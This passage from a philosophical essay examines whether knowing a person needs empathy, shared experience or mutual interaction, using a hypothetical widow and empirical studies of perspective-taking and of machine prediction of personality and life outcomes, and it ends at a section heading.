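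Defenders of simulation reply that the predictors had the wrong inputs, since reading about choosing a ticket is not much like holding a ticket one has chosen. The reply is fair, but it makes simulation look less useful. If people can't accurately imagine owning a lottery ticket, the friend may not be able to accurately imagine having owned a house since 1984.

### Does the simulator have to feel anything?

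None of the four steps refers to how anything feels. The second requires the ability to keep pretended beliefs separate from real ones, and the third requires a decision-making process that works enough like Ruth's to give the same results. A system with both could simulate Ruth whether or not it was conscious. So if people understand one another by simulation, a knower must work like the person she knows, but it doesn't follow that she must have experiences unless nothing could work like a person without them.

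Goldman's version of the theory seems to demand a little more. He thinks the simulator uses introspection to identify the state she has ended up in, and then ascribes a state of that kind to the other person. Gordon denies that she needs to do this. In his view, the friend imagines *being* Ruth, so when she asks "What shall I do about the house?" the question is already about Ruth. The friend doesn't work out what she herself would do and then infer that Ruth would do the same. Even on Goldman's version, it is debatable whether introspection has to be conscious, or whether it would be enough for a system to keep track of its own states.

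The case for consciousness is stronger when the friend wants to know what Ruth feels. In *Empathy*, Zaki and colleagues (2016) distinguish two processes that people often treat as one: experience sharing, in which a person takes on something of another's feeling, and mentalizing, in which she works out what the other thinks or feels. They argue that experience sharing appears earlier in life than mentalizing and changes less as people grow up, which is some reason to think people can do one without the other.

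Some of Goldman's evidence comes from people with brain damage. In 2000, Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man with injuries to the insula and the basal ganglia, areas involved in disgust. He reported less disgust than other people and was bad at recognising it in faces and voices, although he could recognise other emotions. This suggests that people recognise disgust partly with the mechanism that produces it in them. But the injury affected both the mechanism and the feeling, so his case can't show whether the feeling itself helps people recognise disgust.

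Nicolas Danziger and colleagues came closer to separating them in 2006, when they studied people born unable to feel pain. These people judged pain from facial expressions about as well as anyone else. But when they read descriptions of injuries, or watched videos of accidents in which the victim showed no reaction, they tended to underestimate how much the injuries would hurt. So never having felt pain was a handicap mainly when they had to infer it from the situation. Ruth's messages to her family are full of expressions of grief, and a statistical model may be able to learn to recognize grief from them in a similar way. It would be at more of a disadvantage in judging how she will feel on the day the removal van comes.

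### Taking someone's perspective and asking for it

Most people think that imagining yourself in someone else's position helps you understand them. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people to predict the results of experiments testing this belief. About 68 per cent expected people told to imagine themselves in the other person's position to be more accurate than people not told to, and 16 per cent expected them to be less accurate.

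The researchers then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers. Some named the emotion in photographs of faces, eyes or postures, some tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, and some watched people answering questions and decided who was lying. The researchers told one group to imagine being the other person and gave a control group no special instructions. Across these experiments, with 1,103 people in the two groups, those who imagined being the other person did slightly worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the individual experiments showed no clear difference, and in one, imagining being the other person clearly helped. In nine further experiments, people predicted which activities, films, jokes or works of art somebody would like, or which opinions they held. Many were predicting for a spouse, a partner or a friend. Across all 25 experiments,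 those who imagined being the other person were again slightly less accurate.

The final experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, compared imagining with asking. One partner predicted how far the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion, on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, or about half of them. The table gives separate figures for the two groups that asked about half, since each asked about a different half.

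| What the predictor did | Average error on the scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all of them | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking made people more accurate, and imagining made their average error larger. Yet people in every group greatly overestimated how much they had got right, and those who had asked were not much more confident than those who had imagined. In *Through a looking glass darkly*, a 2019 review, Epley and Eyal conclude that getting someone's perspective directly is the most widely effective way to become more accurate.

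These results do not refute simulation. Eyal and colleagues note that the control group also had to think about what the other person believed or felt, and some of them were probably simulating without being told to. The experiments therefore measured what people gain by trying harder to imagine. If the friend already has everything she knows about Ruth in mind, trying harder to imagine being Ruth gives her no new information, and it may lead her to replace a sound guess with an elaborate one.

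Asking has limits too. The couples who asked improved only on the statements they had discussed, because the researchers had picked statements for which knowing one answer was little help in predicting the next. The researchers compare this kind of asking to students getting the answers from the teacher before an exam. Ruth hasn't decided about the house, so her friend can't get the answer from her in the same way, though she can find out what Ruth is weighing up.

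Another experiment suggests that people's own reactions can tell them a lot about how someone else felt, if they see what that person saw. Zhou, Majka and Epley showed people images chosen to provoke emotion and recorded their faces. Other people then guessed how each viewer had felt, either by watching the recording or by looking at the images themselves. Their guesses were far more accurate when they looked at the images, although they tended to overestimate how much they could learn from the faces. A simulation theorist would expect this, since someone looking at an image can use her own response to it. A theory-theorist can answer that most people also have general beliefs about which pictures are disgusting.

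*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested how well people imagine their own future feelings. Students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the date, and others knew only how much another student had enjoyed theirs. Those who knew only the other student's reaction predicted their own more accurately. The same was true when students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by their peers. The experiments had only 25 and 88 participants. In both, people wrongly believed that information about the event would be more useful than another person's reaction to it.

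The result counts against simulation as a procedure, because the students had the best possible model of their own minds and still did better with a stranger's report. But a stranger's report is only useful if people react alike, and simulation depends on that too. The students didn't need imagination or feeling to benefit from the report. A company could collect reports from thousands of widows who had sold their houses, and its model could use them to forecast Ruth's feelings about selling more easily than her friend could.

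### Having been through the same thing

The friend has never lost a husband, but Ruth's brother has lost his wife. *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* describes the common view that this gives the brother an advantage, because seeing someone in mourning brings back memories of one's own loss, which make the other person's situation easier to interpret. But much of the evidence for this view concerns how much empathy people feel, and someone can feel strong empathy for a state the other person isn't in.

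In a 2010 study, Sara Hodges and colleagues filmed 20 women who had just had their first child. Sixty other women watched the films and guessed what the mothers were thinking. Of these viewers, 20 had just had a first child, 20 were pregnant with one, and 20 had never been pregnant. The viewers who had just given birth expressed more concern for the mothers in the films and claimed to understand them better, but their guesses were hardly more accurate. They did better only than the women who had never been pregnant, and only at guessing attitudes typical of new mothers, not what a particular mother was thinking.

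Knowledge of what is typical can come from other sources. In *Reading Between the Minds*, 161 people guessed the thoughts of new mothers, and guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother tended to be more accurate, especially when the mother's actual thoughts were stereotypical. This somewhat supports theory-theory, since a stereotype is a general belief about what people of a certain kind think. It also means that the small advantage of having had a baby was in knowledge of what is typical, which a statistical model is good at acquiring.

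Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, thought the study of new mothers was too small to settle the matter, and expected that similar experience would help. Across four studies, a total of 803 participants watched short videos of young women describing a painful experience, such as a partner's cheating or a parent's illness. Participants rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with her own. Participants also said how familiar they were with that kind of experience.

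People who were more familiar with the experience in the video were less accurate in all four studies. In the first two, this was true only of people who tried to imagine the woman's feelings, not of those who imagined how they would feel in her place. In the third, which the researchers registered in advance and ran with new videos, it was true whatever the instructions. About 77 per cent of participants in that study expected people with similar experience to be more accurate. Distress may partly explain the results. In the fourth study, people who had been through something similar were more distressed by the video, and people who were more distressed made worse judgments. Mindful magazine describes a study by Kang with a similar outcome, in which people who had shared the speaker's experience also remembered fewer details of the story.

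The researchers couldn't assign people to have had a parent fall ill, so those with similar experience may have differed from the rest in other ways. The question about familiarity also included things that had happened to "someone I know". But the second study tested projection more directly. Before rating the woman's feelings, half the participants had to say how they themselves would have felt, and they were less accurate than the others. In Ruth's case, the brother may be attending to his memory of the first months without his wife when he should be attending to Ruth.

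He may also have forgotten how hard it was. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, studied how people who have endured something distressing judge somebody who can't endure it. In one of their five studies, 54 participants at a Chicago polar plunge, where people jump into icy water, read about Pat, who waits for his turn, decides he can't stand the cold, and goes home. Some read the story before their own plunge and others within a week after it. In another study, participants judged somebody who did badly on an exhausting exam, and the researchers decided which participants had already taken it.

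Those who had already been through the ordeal judged the person who failed more harshly than did people who had never faced it or were still going through it. When the person in the story managed to endure, people with past experience judged him more favourably than people with none. In Ruttan and colleagues' explanation, people remember that a past ordeal was painful but can't bring back the feeling, and they also know that they got through it. Together these make the ordeal seem easier than it was. The brother might remember that he had given away his wife's clothes by the summer, and wonder why Ruth still can't open a desk drawer.

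This is evidence about compassion, and someone who judges a person harshly could still be right about what that person feels. But thinking that an ordeal was easier than it was is a mistake about the experience itself. Ruttan and colleagues also describe research in which people who had heard a joke several times became worse at predicting how funny others would find it, because they didn't account for having grown used to it.

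Other evidence is more favorable to the brother. BPS Research Digest (2016) describes a study in which students saw an actor, posing as a fellow student, doing a tedious task although he was ill and had a doctor's appointment. Students who had been through more adversity gave him more help. But their hardships varied, and nobody asked them to judge someone who had failed to overcome a difficulty they had overcome themselves. Hardship may make people readier to help in general and still make them impatient with someone who can't cope with the same hardship.

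### Seeing why a feeling makes sense

All of these experiments score people on whether they can say what somebody feels. Olivia Bailey argues in *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding* (2022) that empathy has another aim. She takes empathy to be a way of imagining someone's perspective that involves feeling something oneself. She thinks it lets us see directly that another person's emotion makes sense given how things look to that person. Bailey calls this humane understanding, and holds that people have a deep need to receive it from others and that it is valuable to them even if it has no further use.

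Suppose Ruth is furious with her husband for dying before he had sorted out the accounts. The model might detect the anger from her messages and assign it a probability. The biographer might add that anger at the dead is common in the first year. Ruth's friend imagines sitting up at midnight with a shoebox of receipts, and for a moment she is furious with him too. All three may be equally accurate about what Ruth feels, but only the friend has what Bailey describes. The difference is like that between finding a joke funny and knowing it is funny because everyone laughs at it.

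If Bailey is right, this kind of understanding requires a knower who can feel, partly because of how she defines it. A sceptic may therefore ask what the feeling adds. Dray thought we could see that an action was reasonable by going through the person's reasons, and perhaps the biographer could see in the same way that Ruth's anger is reasonable. I think Bailey's view is stronger when part of a feeling is how important something seems. Someone could agree that the muddled accounts are a reason for anger and still not see how they could matter *that much* to a woman who has just lost her husband.

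Her account is harder to defend when the empathiser is wrong. Suppose the friend believes Ruth dreads leaving the house. She imagines the dread, feels some of it, and sees why it makes sense. But Ruth is in fact tempted to leave and ashamed of being tempted. The friend has understood a feeling that somebody might have had, but not Ruth's. She can't tell from the experience of empathising that she is wrong, which was Hempel's point about historians. So accuracy scores don't measure humane understanding, but they do measure something it requires. Evidence that people are often wrong about one another's feelings therefore suggests that they have less humane understanding than they think.

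A second mistake is harder to detect with such scores. The friend might be right that Ruth is sad about selling, but think the reason is that the children grew up there, when it is that Ruth's husband never finished the conservatory. The friend would get full marks on a list of ten emotions without seeing why Ruth's sadness makes sense. Bailey is right that accuracy about feelings can leave out this understanding, although the friend is still wrong about a fact.

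Bailey could reply that a mistaken attempt at empathy is still worth something, because making the effort can be a way of caring about someone. That may be true, but Ruth's need was to have somebody understand her, and caring about her doesn't meet that need by itself. Nor does her feeling that somebody has understood. In the study of new mothers, how much empathy the mothers believed they had received seemed to depend on whether they knew that the other woman had had a baby too, even though having had one made little difference to accuracy. Ruth might likewise feel that her brother understands her because he is a widower. (Experiments in which people learn that an AI system wrote a sympathetic message raise the same problem.)

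The experiments and Bailey's account fit together better if asking comes before imagining. Once Ruth has said that she is tempted to leave and ashamed of it, her friend can know what Ruth feels without imagining anything. The friend may still find the shame baffling, since nobody else would blame Ruth for moving somewhere warmer. If she then imagines telling her own children that she is selling the house their father died in, she may begin to understand Ruth's shame.

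## Is knowing someone a relationship between two people?

When Ruth's friend asks what is so shameful about selling the house, she needs Ruth to answer. She and the biographer can each imagine the shame without Ruth, but neither can have the conversation without her. Some philosophers think that dealings like this make it true that one person knows another. On their view, if the two women had never exchanged a word, the friend would not know Ruth, however much she had found out about her.

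### Benton's conditions

Benton thinks hearing about someone and perceiving them are never enough to know them. He imagines Juan and Julia, who have gone to the same large committee meetings for years. Each knows the other's name and job, and each has heard the other make suggestions. But they have never spoken to each other, and most people would say they don't know each other.

Benton's main condition, which he calls Encounter, has three clauses. One person knows another personally only if:

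1. the two have had reciprocal causal contact,
2. in which the first treated the second second-personally, and
3. the second treated the first second-personally.

Treating someone second-personally means dealing with them as a "you". Such contact is reciprocal if each person responds to the other.

A stalker who watches from a distance doesn't meet the second and third clauses, even if he knows his victim's whole timetable. Someone who writes every week to a singer and never gets a reply doesn't meet the third. Benton argues that the first clause is also needed, using an example in which Maud writes to Jim, whom she has never met, and by coincidence Jim writes to Maud. Neither letter arrives. Each has addressed the other as "you", yet they don't know each other. Benton thinks they still wouldn't know each other if both letters arrived but neither of them wrote back. Pen pals who do write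 back can know each other without ever meeting in person.

Ruth's biographer fails all three clauses. Ruth's brother once satisfied them, but Benton thinks people must keep dealing with each other to keep knowing each other, so it may be more accurate to say that the brother used to know her. How much contact is enough depends on the context. A person can say she knows somebody she met yesterday, but several meetings with Barack Obama might not be enough for her to say she knows him. Benton offers only necessary conditions, and he doubts that anyone can state sufficient ones.

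He also accepts a principle he calls Symmetry: if one person knows another personally, the second also knows the first, though perhaps less well. "I know Beth, but she doesn't know me" does sound odd. Benton applies the principle to amnesia. If Ruth forgot her friend completely, the friend would keep all her information about Ruth, but the two would no longer know each other. This is hard to accept, because a woman whose husband has dementia may well say that he doesn't know her any more but that she still knows him. In his later paper, Benton keeps Symmetry but says that little in his argument depends on it.

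Two further principles separate knowing a person from knowing facts. Under Autonomy, someone can know any number of truths about a person without knowing that person, and can know the person without knowing any particular set of truths about them. Benton illustrates the second claim with Conrad, a conman who has lied to Beatrice about nearly everything. Most of what she believes about him is false, but Benton thinks she has been deceived by someone she knows.

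Opacity says that people can know someone without believing that they do. In its example, James goes to war without learning that his sweetheart is pregnant. She dies soon after giving birth to a daughter, Lydia, whom another family adopts. Years later James keeps a shop in the town where Lydia lives. She comes in for sweets, sometimes daily, and the two get to know each other. When he asks about her family, she says that she is adopted and never knew her father, which is false because James is her father.

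Lydia at least believes that she knows the shopkeeper. In another of Benton's cases, Sam loves Rachel, who has gone missing. He doesn't know whether she is alive, so he can't say whether he knows her or only knew her. In fact she is alive on a remote island, and he still knows her.

### Lucy and Benjamin in the forest

A puzzle that Richard Sharvy published in 1974 helps to show what people gain by meeting that they couldn't gain by watching each other. Lucy and Benjamin are in a thick forest, and neither knows that the other is there. In a clearing, Lucy writes "Lucy was here" on a large rock while Benjamin watches from a hiding place. When she has gone, he comes out and writes "Benjamin was here", and now Lucy is hiding and watching him. He leaves, and she comes out and writes something else while he watches. Their knowledge builds up in layers:

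- After the first message, Benjamin knows that Lucy is in the forest.
- After the second, Lucy knows that Benjamin is in the forest, and also that he knows she is.
- After the third, Benjamin knows that Lucy knows both of these things.

They could go on adding layers indefinitely. Sharvy thought that if they met and looked each other in the eye, both would learn one simple truth that implies every layer but isn't implied by any finite number of them. The puzzle is to say what that truth is.

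Benton answers that it is "We see each other", or, as Lucy or Benjamin might put it, "I see you while you see me". It can't be "Lucy sees Benjamin while Benjamin sees Lucy", because a birdwatcher with binoculars could learn that and tell his wife. Neither he nor his wife could learn what Lucy and Benjamin would express by saying "we".

This answer works only if "see each other" means more than it usually does. Two neighbours peering round their curtains may each see the other without realising that the other is looking, and then none of the layers follows. Benton deals with this by treating the face-to-face setting as part of what the sentence means. He also allows that, on some theories, Lucy and the birdwatcher believe the same proposition but grasp it in different ways. Physicalists said much the same about Jackson's Mary, arguing that she learns an old fact under a new concept. So the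 puzzle doesn't prove that there are facts only the two participants can know, though it does make it plausible that watching someone, for however long, never amounts to meeting them.

Suppose Ruth has been sleeping on the sofa since the funeral. Her friend has noticed the blankets, and both of them know that Ruth saw her notice. Then one evening Ruth says, "I can't sleep in that room." Her friend learns almost nothing new about where Ruth sleeps, but now they can talk about it.

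### What the other person contributes

Lucy and Benjamin have only exchanged a look. In *Wandering in Darkness* (2010), Eleonore Stump imagines Mary, who starts with far more information. Mary has grown up without dealing with another person, but she has read everything that third-person descriptions can convey, including that her mother loves her. Stump thinks that Mary learns something new when they finally meet, and that the main thing new to her is her mother.

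Mary also learns what it is like to be loved, and a critic might say that this is all she learns. But she would already have known this if a devoted nurse had brought her up, and she still wouldn't have known her mother until they met.

Stump's story supports the claim that knowing a person goes beyond knowing facts about her, but it doesn't support Encounter. Stump thinks stories can convey some of what Mary gains, and as Benton notes, on her view people can know the dead and even characters in novels. Ruth's biographer, after four years with the letters, might therefore know Ruth by Stump's standard, but she wouldn't by Benton's, because Ruth has never answered her.

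Matheson (2010), in *Knowing Persons*, explains the other person's part differently. He thinks knowing someone personally is knowing facts about her after all, but facts she has communicated herself. This explains why Ruth has to take an active part in being known, and why her friend can't just pass that knowledge on. If the friend tells a neighbour that Ruth sleeps on the sofa, the neighbour learns the fact from the friend and not from Ruth.

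Matheson's account is simpler than Benton's, because it doesn't need a separate kind of knowledge. But Matheson requires the person known to be aware that she has communicated something personal. A baby has no such awareness, and Benton wants to allow that babies and their carers know each other. Benton also asks what is lost when someone dies. After her husband's death, Ruth still knows everything he told her about himself, but she now says that she *knew* him.

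Other philosophers, including Bonnie Talbert and David Lauer, also treat dealing with someone as a "you" as central to knowing them. As Benton describes Talbert's account, two people build a "shared world" by doing things and talking together, and each becomes skilled at dealing with the other in particular. Ruth's friend, for example, knows when to press a question and when to drop it. She may be unable to explain how she can tell, and the same approach might not work with anyone else.

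Talbert also holds that the other person must consent to be known and that sincerity matters, which would count against the claim that Beatrice knows Conrad. Benton thinks both accounts can be right, because Talbert's is about knowing somebody well and his is about knowing them at all.

### Knowing and acknowledging

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell thought that philosophers had misunderstood what people want when they want to know another mind. A sceptic says that nobody can know another person's pain, because nobody else can have it. Cavell replied with a story about two brothers, First and Second. When someone whips First, Second feels the very same pain, even from miles away, and Second never has any pain of his own.

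Second has exactly what the sceptic wanted, but he can't contrast his brother's pain with his own, so he can't easily respond to First as *someone else* who is hurt. Bäckström (2013) points out in *Seeing People and Knowing You* that if Second said "You are in pain", it would be unclear whether he was comforting his brother or complaining. This is a further reason to doubt that having lost a spouse helps Ruth's brother know her better, since even if he had exactly her grief, he would still have to notice that it was hers.

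Cavell thought that another person's suffering calls for acknowledgment. Witherspoon, in *From Deflection to Acknowledgment*, explains this with Cavell's example of a late teacher. A teacher hurrying across campus and looking at his watch knows that he is late for class. He can walk in and start as if nothing had happened, or he can say, "I know I'm late." By saying it, he accepts that the students can hold him responsible for being late, even though he tells them nothing new.

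Witherspoon also imagines a heartbroken woman who confides in a philosopher. He says he can't strictly confirm that she is upset but will treat her as though she is, and he offers her a hug and a tissue. She could reasonably find this infuriating. It would be worse if he hid his doubts and she found out later. Whatever their reason for wanting others to know how they feel, people want more than appropriate behaviour.

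So acknowledging something requires knowing it. But people can know something and refuse to acknowledge it, as Ruth's son does if he realises that the stairs frighten her, fits a handrail, and never mentions it. Cavell says explicitly that acknowledgment goes beyond knowledge because the person has to do or reveal something, not because they have to know more. It is therefore unclear how far Cavell supports Benton, since his view suggests that what happens between Ruth and her friend is partly something they do with their knowledge.

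P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture on moral responsibility. We take the *participant attitude* when we deal with someone as a party to a relationship, and the *objective attitude* when we see them as something to manage, treat, cure or train. Suppose Ruth's son wants her to sell and plans how to get her to do it, waiting for a cold week and mentioning the grandchildren before the money. He may love her and predict each of her reactions correctly, but he is managing her. He would be taking the participant attitude if he told her that he thought she should sell, explained why, and listened to her reply.

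Strawson thought the objective attitude could include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. He called the two attitudes profoundly opposed, though not wholly exclusive, and the son might switch between them in an afternoon. Benton uses the distinction to argue that some feelings make most sense between people who know each other. If Ruth sells after the company's model predicted that she wouldn't, she hasn't let the model down. But if she promised to talk to her friend before signing anything and then signed without doing so, her friend could feel let down even after correctly predicting it.

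However, Benton doesn't quite require Strawson's participant attitude. Conrad regards Beatrice as someone to be managed, but Benton still thinks they know each other. Benton holds that a relationship of mutual address can exist without respect or empathy, though people can build both on it.

### Farkas's case against interpersonal knowledge

Farkas agrees with much of this. She accepts that people get to know each other only by dealing with each other, and that these dealings matter enormously and are typically mutual. She says her world would collapse if she learnt that her friends and family were computer simulations, whereas she would happily eat a simulated steak. But she denies that addressing someone as "you" gives a special way of finding out about them, or that knowing a person is, strictly speaking, knowledge.

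Farkas's case for the first denial starts from self-knowledge. Only Ruth is directly aware of her grief. Her friend has to rely on what Ruth says and how she looks and sounds, and anyone in the next room with the door open could do the same. The secret policeman in *The Lives of Others* is in a similar position. Farkas thinks people learn more about those they talk to only because conversation provides more evidence. She compares this to the behaviourist view that we know ourselves best because we spend the most time with ourselves.

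Bäckström's work suggests a reply. When the friend sees Ruth smile at nothing, she can ask Ruth what she is smiling about, and she expects Ruth to know without having to observe herself. Someone who observes that a tree is falling can't ask the tree why. Once Ruth answers, both of them know why she smiled, and both know that they know. The policeman can't ask the writer anything without giving himself away.

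But he can hear the answer when somebody else asks, and he then learns the same fact about the writer. He still can't have knowledge that he and the writer *share*. That is a real difference, but it hardly counts against Farkas, who can say that the two of them haven't talked, so he can't know that they have.

Farkas argues for her second denial by considering two accounts of what it is to know Ruth. On the first, it is just knowing facts about her that one has learnt by meeting her, which makes it ordinary factual knowledge with a special origin, like knowledge gained by seeing. On the second, which Farkas leans towards, it involves something more. She thinks this extra element is an attitude, that of regarding another person as a subject. She compares friendship, which requires the friends to care about each other. Caring isn't a way of getting something right, so it isn't knowledge. If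 someone replies that purely cognitive systems with no social or emotional side could know each other, Farkas asks what those systems would have besides facts learnt in a certain way.

Farkas also compares knowing a person with the biblical use of "know" to mean having sex. People who have sex usually learn something about each other, but the word refers to what they did, not to what they learnt. Similarly, a man may say that he knew a girl at school who kept snakes. He uses the past tense because they no longer meet, not because he has forgotten anything about her. Benton uses this feature of the verb to show that knowing a person isn't knowing facts about her, and Farkas uses it to show that knowing a person isn't knowledge at all. The case of Lydia also supports Farkas, because Lydia knows her father without realising it in the same way that she buys sweets from him without realising it,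 and buying sweets isn't a kind of knowledge.

One of Benton's two answers is that people who deal with each other acquire a skill and a way of understanding each other that organises the facts they know. Farkas already counts skills as knowledge, so she could grant this. She could add that a careful observer might learn much of what the friend knows about handling Ruth, though he couldn't be sure that Ruth would respond to *him* in the same way.

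Benton's other answer is a case in which Tom has promised to do something by a certain time, and the time has passed. Jill and Sam know the same facts about Tom's promise and his reliability, but only Jill knows Tom. Benton thinks that Jill can reasonably go on believing for longer than Sam that Tom will keep his word. If so, knowing Tom affects what it is rational to believe, which is true of knowledge but not of mere relationships.

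Jill and Sam may not have the same evidence. Jill remembers how Tom looked when he promised, and she may not be able to put that into words for Sam. In support, Benton compares the case to a court's preference for hearing from an eyewitness over someone who has been told the same facts. But an eyewitness may never have spoken to the accused, so the comparison shows only that it is better to have learnt something at first hand, as the secret policeman did.

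Farkas seems to be right that conversation doesn't give a special kind of access to another mind, but her claim about the attitude is less secure. Regarding someone as a subject, unlike caring about them, can be a mistake. If Ruth has confided in someone who turns out not to exist, her error isn't only emotional. Farkas says the attitude involves more than representing someone as having a mind, but it seems to include that, and to that extent a person can get it right.

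### Alice, Bob and the robots

A different challenge to Benton comes from a blog post of May 2026. The philosopher Pruss (2026), in *Second person knowledge and reciprocal interaction*, argues that two people could have all this knowledge of each other without ever interacting. His story needs two planets, Earth and Twin Earth, on which everything has so far happened in exactly the same way by chance. Alice and Bob live on Earth and have never had any dealings. Then several things happen:

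1. Someone moves Bob to Twin Earth without his noticing, and sends Twin Earth's own Alice and Bob on holiday to another planet.
2. On Earth, a robot that looks just like Bob takes his place. On Twin Earth, a robot that looks just like Alice takes hers. Both robots run on unintelligent software that produces random human-like behaviour.
3. Alice meets the robot Bob, and Bob meets the robot Alice. Each seems to be getting to know somebody, and each behaves in character.
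4. By sheer chance, the robot Bob does exactly what the real Bob is doing on Twin Earth, and the robot Alice does exactly what the real Alice is doing on Earth.
5. Finally, Alice and Bob learn everything that has happened, and see photographs of each other.

Until the last step, neither Alice nor Bob knows anyone through these interactions. But afterwards Alice can reason that the real Bob said and did everything she saw the robot do, in response to exactly what she said and did. She therefore seems to know as much about him as she would if they had spent the time together, and the same goes for Bob. Yet nothing Alice did affected what Bob did next.

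Pruss offers three possible verdicts. Alice and Bob might know each other in the second-personal sense, in which case Encounter is false. They might not know each other in that sense, but still have everything that makes such knowledge worth having *as knowledge*. Or interaction might make some relevant difference that is hard to identify. A reader commented that knowing Steve may be like knowing oak trees or Washington. On this view, knowing Steve helps you make good guesses about new questions, such as whether he would like a certain present, and you could also get this knowledge from the right stories. Pruss replied that he was very sympathetic to this, but that defenders of interpersonal knowledge weren't.

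A defender of Encounter can first point to Maud and Jim. If each had read the other's letter and neither had written back, each would have learnt something about the other, but they still wouldn't know each other. Alice and Bob have learnt far more, but also through two one-way processes, and neither was even addressing the other. Alice also depends on whoever told her that the robot's behaviour matched Bob's, and Benton holds that nobody can get to know a person at second hand.

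The defender can also say more about the difference that Pruss finds hard to identify. In a real conversation, Bob's reply depends on what Alice says. Here, Bob couldn't hear Alice, so he would have gone on the same way if she had asked a different question. Suppose Bob promised the robot Alice that he would help her move house, and the real Alice heard the same words from the robot Bob. If Bob didn't help, it would be strange for the real Alice to complain that he had broken a promise to her. She also can't thank him for being kind to her or forgive him for being rude to her, since he has been neither.

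This gives good reason to reject the first verdict. The second is harder to dismiss, because promises, thanks and forgiveness aren't information about Bob. Someone who thinks that knowledge is only what one has found out can say that Alice has found out everything but lacks a relationship with Bob. That is Farkas's position, and Pruss's story supports it better than it supports the claim that Alice and Bob know each other.

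### A correspondent who may be a bot

Benton's example of someone who suspects that an online contact is a bot fits Ruth's case. Suppose she has been writing since June to someone called Margaret on a website for widows. In August she notices how quickly the replies come and is no longer sure she knows anyone called Margaret. Then in October she meets Margaret, the woman who wrote the replies. According to Benton, Ruth can now rightly say that they have known each other for most of that time, including the weeks when she doubted it.

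If Margaret had been a bot, Ruth would have known nobody, though she might have guessed the next message equally well. The difference is that nobody would have been offering Ruth their own thoughts or paying attention to hers.

Margaret may be hopeless at predicting what Ruth will do about the house, since she has never seen it and has been wrong about the garden twice. But the company could improve its model until it predicted every decision Ruth made and still be no closer to meeting any of Benton's three clauses.

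## How well can machines predict individual people?

The company's model is hypothetical, so its forecasts of Ruth have been as accurate as each argument required. Researchers have tested real models on people for more than a decade. The better models guess a person's answers to a personality questionnaire about as well as the person's friends do. They are much worse at predicting what will happen to someone over the next few years, and for some kinds of choice, more information about the person doesn't improve their predictions.

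### Facebook Likes against friends

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a statistical model's judgments of people's personalities with those of their Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry). The model predicted each volunteer's scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, and friends rated the volunteers on a shorter questionnaire. The volunteers' own scores correlated more strongly with the model's predictions (r = 0.56) than with their friends' ratings (r = 0.49).

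A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. To see what 0.56 amounts to, pick two volunteers at random and ask which of them is more outgoing by her own account. If predicted and actual scores together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that the prediction puts the two women in the right order is

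1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0 this gives a half, which is coin-tossing. At r = 0.56 the arcsine is about 0.594, and the chance is about 69 per cent. At r = 0.49 it is about 66 per cent. So out of every hundred pairs, the model orders about three more correctly than the friends do, and both get roughly a third of them wrong.

"Friends" here includes everyone from colleagues to spouses. Youyou et al. also reported the human judges' accuracy by relationship, and spouses did best, at about r = 0.58. The model became more accurate as it got more Likes. It needed about 10 to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend, and 300 for a spouse. The average volunteer had 227, so for a typical volunteer a spouse was still slightly more accurate than the model.

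The comparison favoured the model in two ways. Youyou and colleagues trained it on other volunteers' questionnaire scores, so it had learnt directly how people with certain Likes tend to describe themselves. No friend had practised on thousands of such examples. The friends also answered only ten questions about each volunteer, and a short questionnaire gives a less precise score than a long one, which lowers the correlation however well the friend knows the volunteer. But the friends had known the volunteers in person, while the model had only a list of web pages they had Liked.

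### What happens to people later

Five years later, Matthew Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues published a result much less favourable for machine prediction, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They had run a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, using an American study that had followed several thousand families since a child's birth. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected until the child was about nine. The teams had to predict six things about the family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, whether the family had faced eviction, how severe its material hardship was, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training.

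Teams could see the age-15 results for half of the families and built their models on those. The organisers scored the models on families whose results they had held back. Their measure was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

On the R² scale, a model that does no better than predicting the average outcome scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark, a simple model with four variables, did almost as well. When predictions are well scaled, R² is close to the square of r, so the Facebook model's r of 0.56 corresponds to an R² of about 0.31. That is higher than the teams' best scores, although the Facebook model used a list of Likes and the teams had 13,000 variables.

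Part of the explanation is that the targets differ. A personality score combines many answers about how someone has behaved for years, which cancels much of the noise, whereas an eviction can depend on one bad month. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) separates two sources of error. Some errors come from events that happen after the data end, which no model can find traces of in the data. Others arise because a model has too few cases to learn from, and data on more families would reduce those.

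The company's model of Ruth has both difficulties. Her shopping in February could not have revealed that her husband would die in April, but the company could reduce the second kind of error by collecting data on more widows. The teams in the Challenge worked before large language models existed. A newer system might do better with the same records, but it couldn't recover events that nobody had recorded.

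### A few minutes of talk

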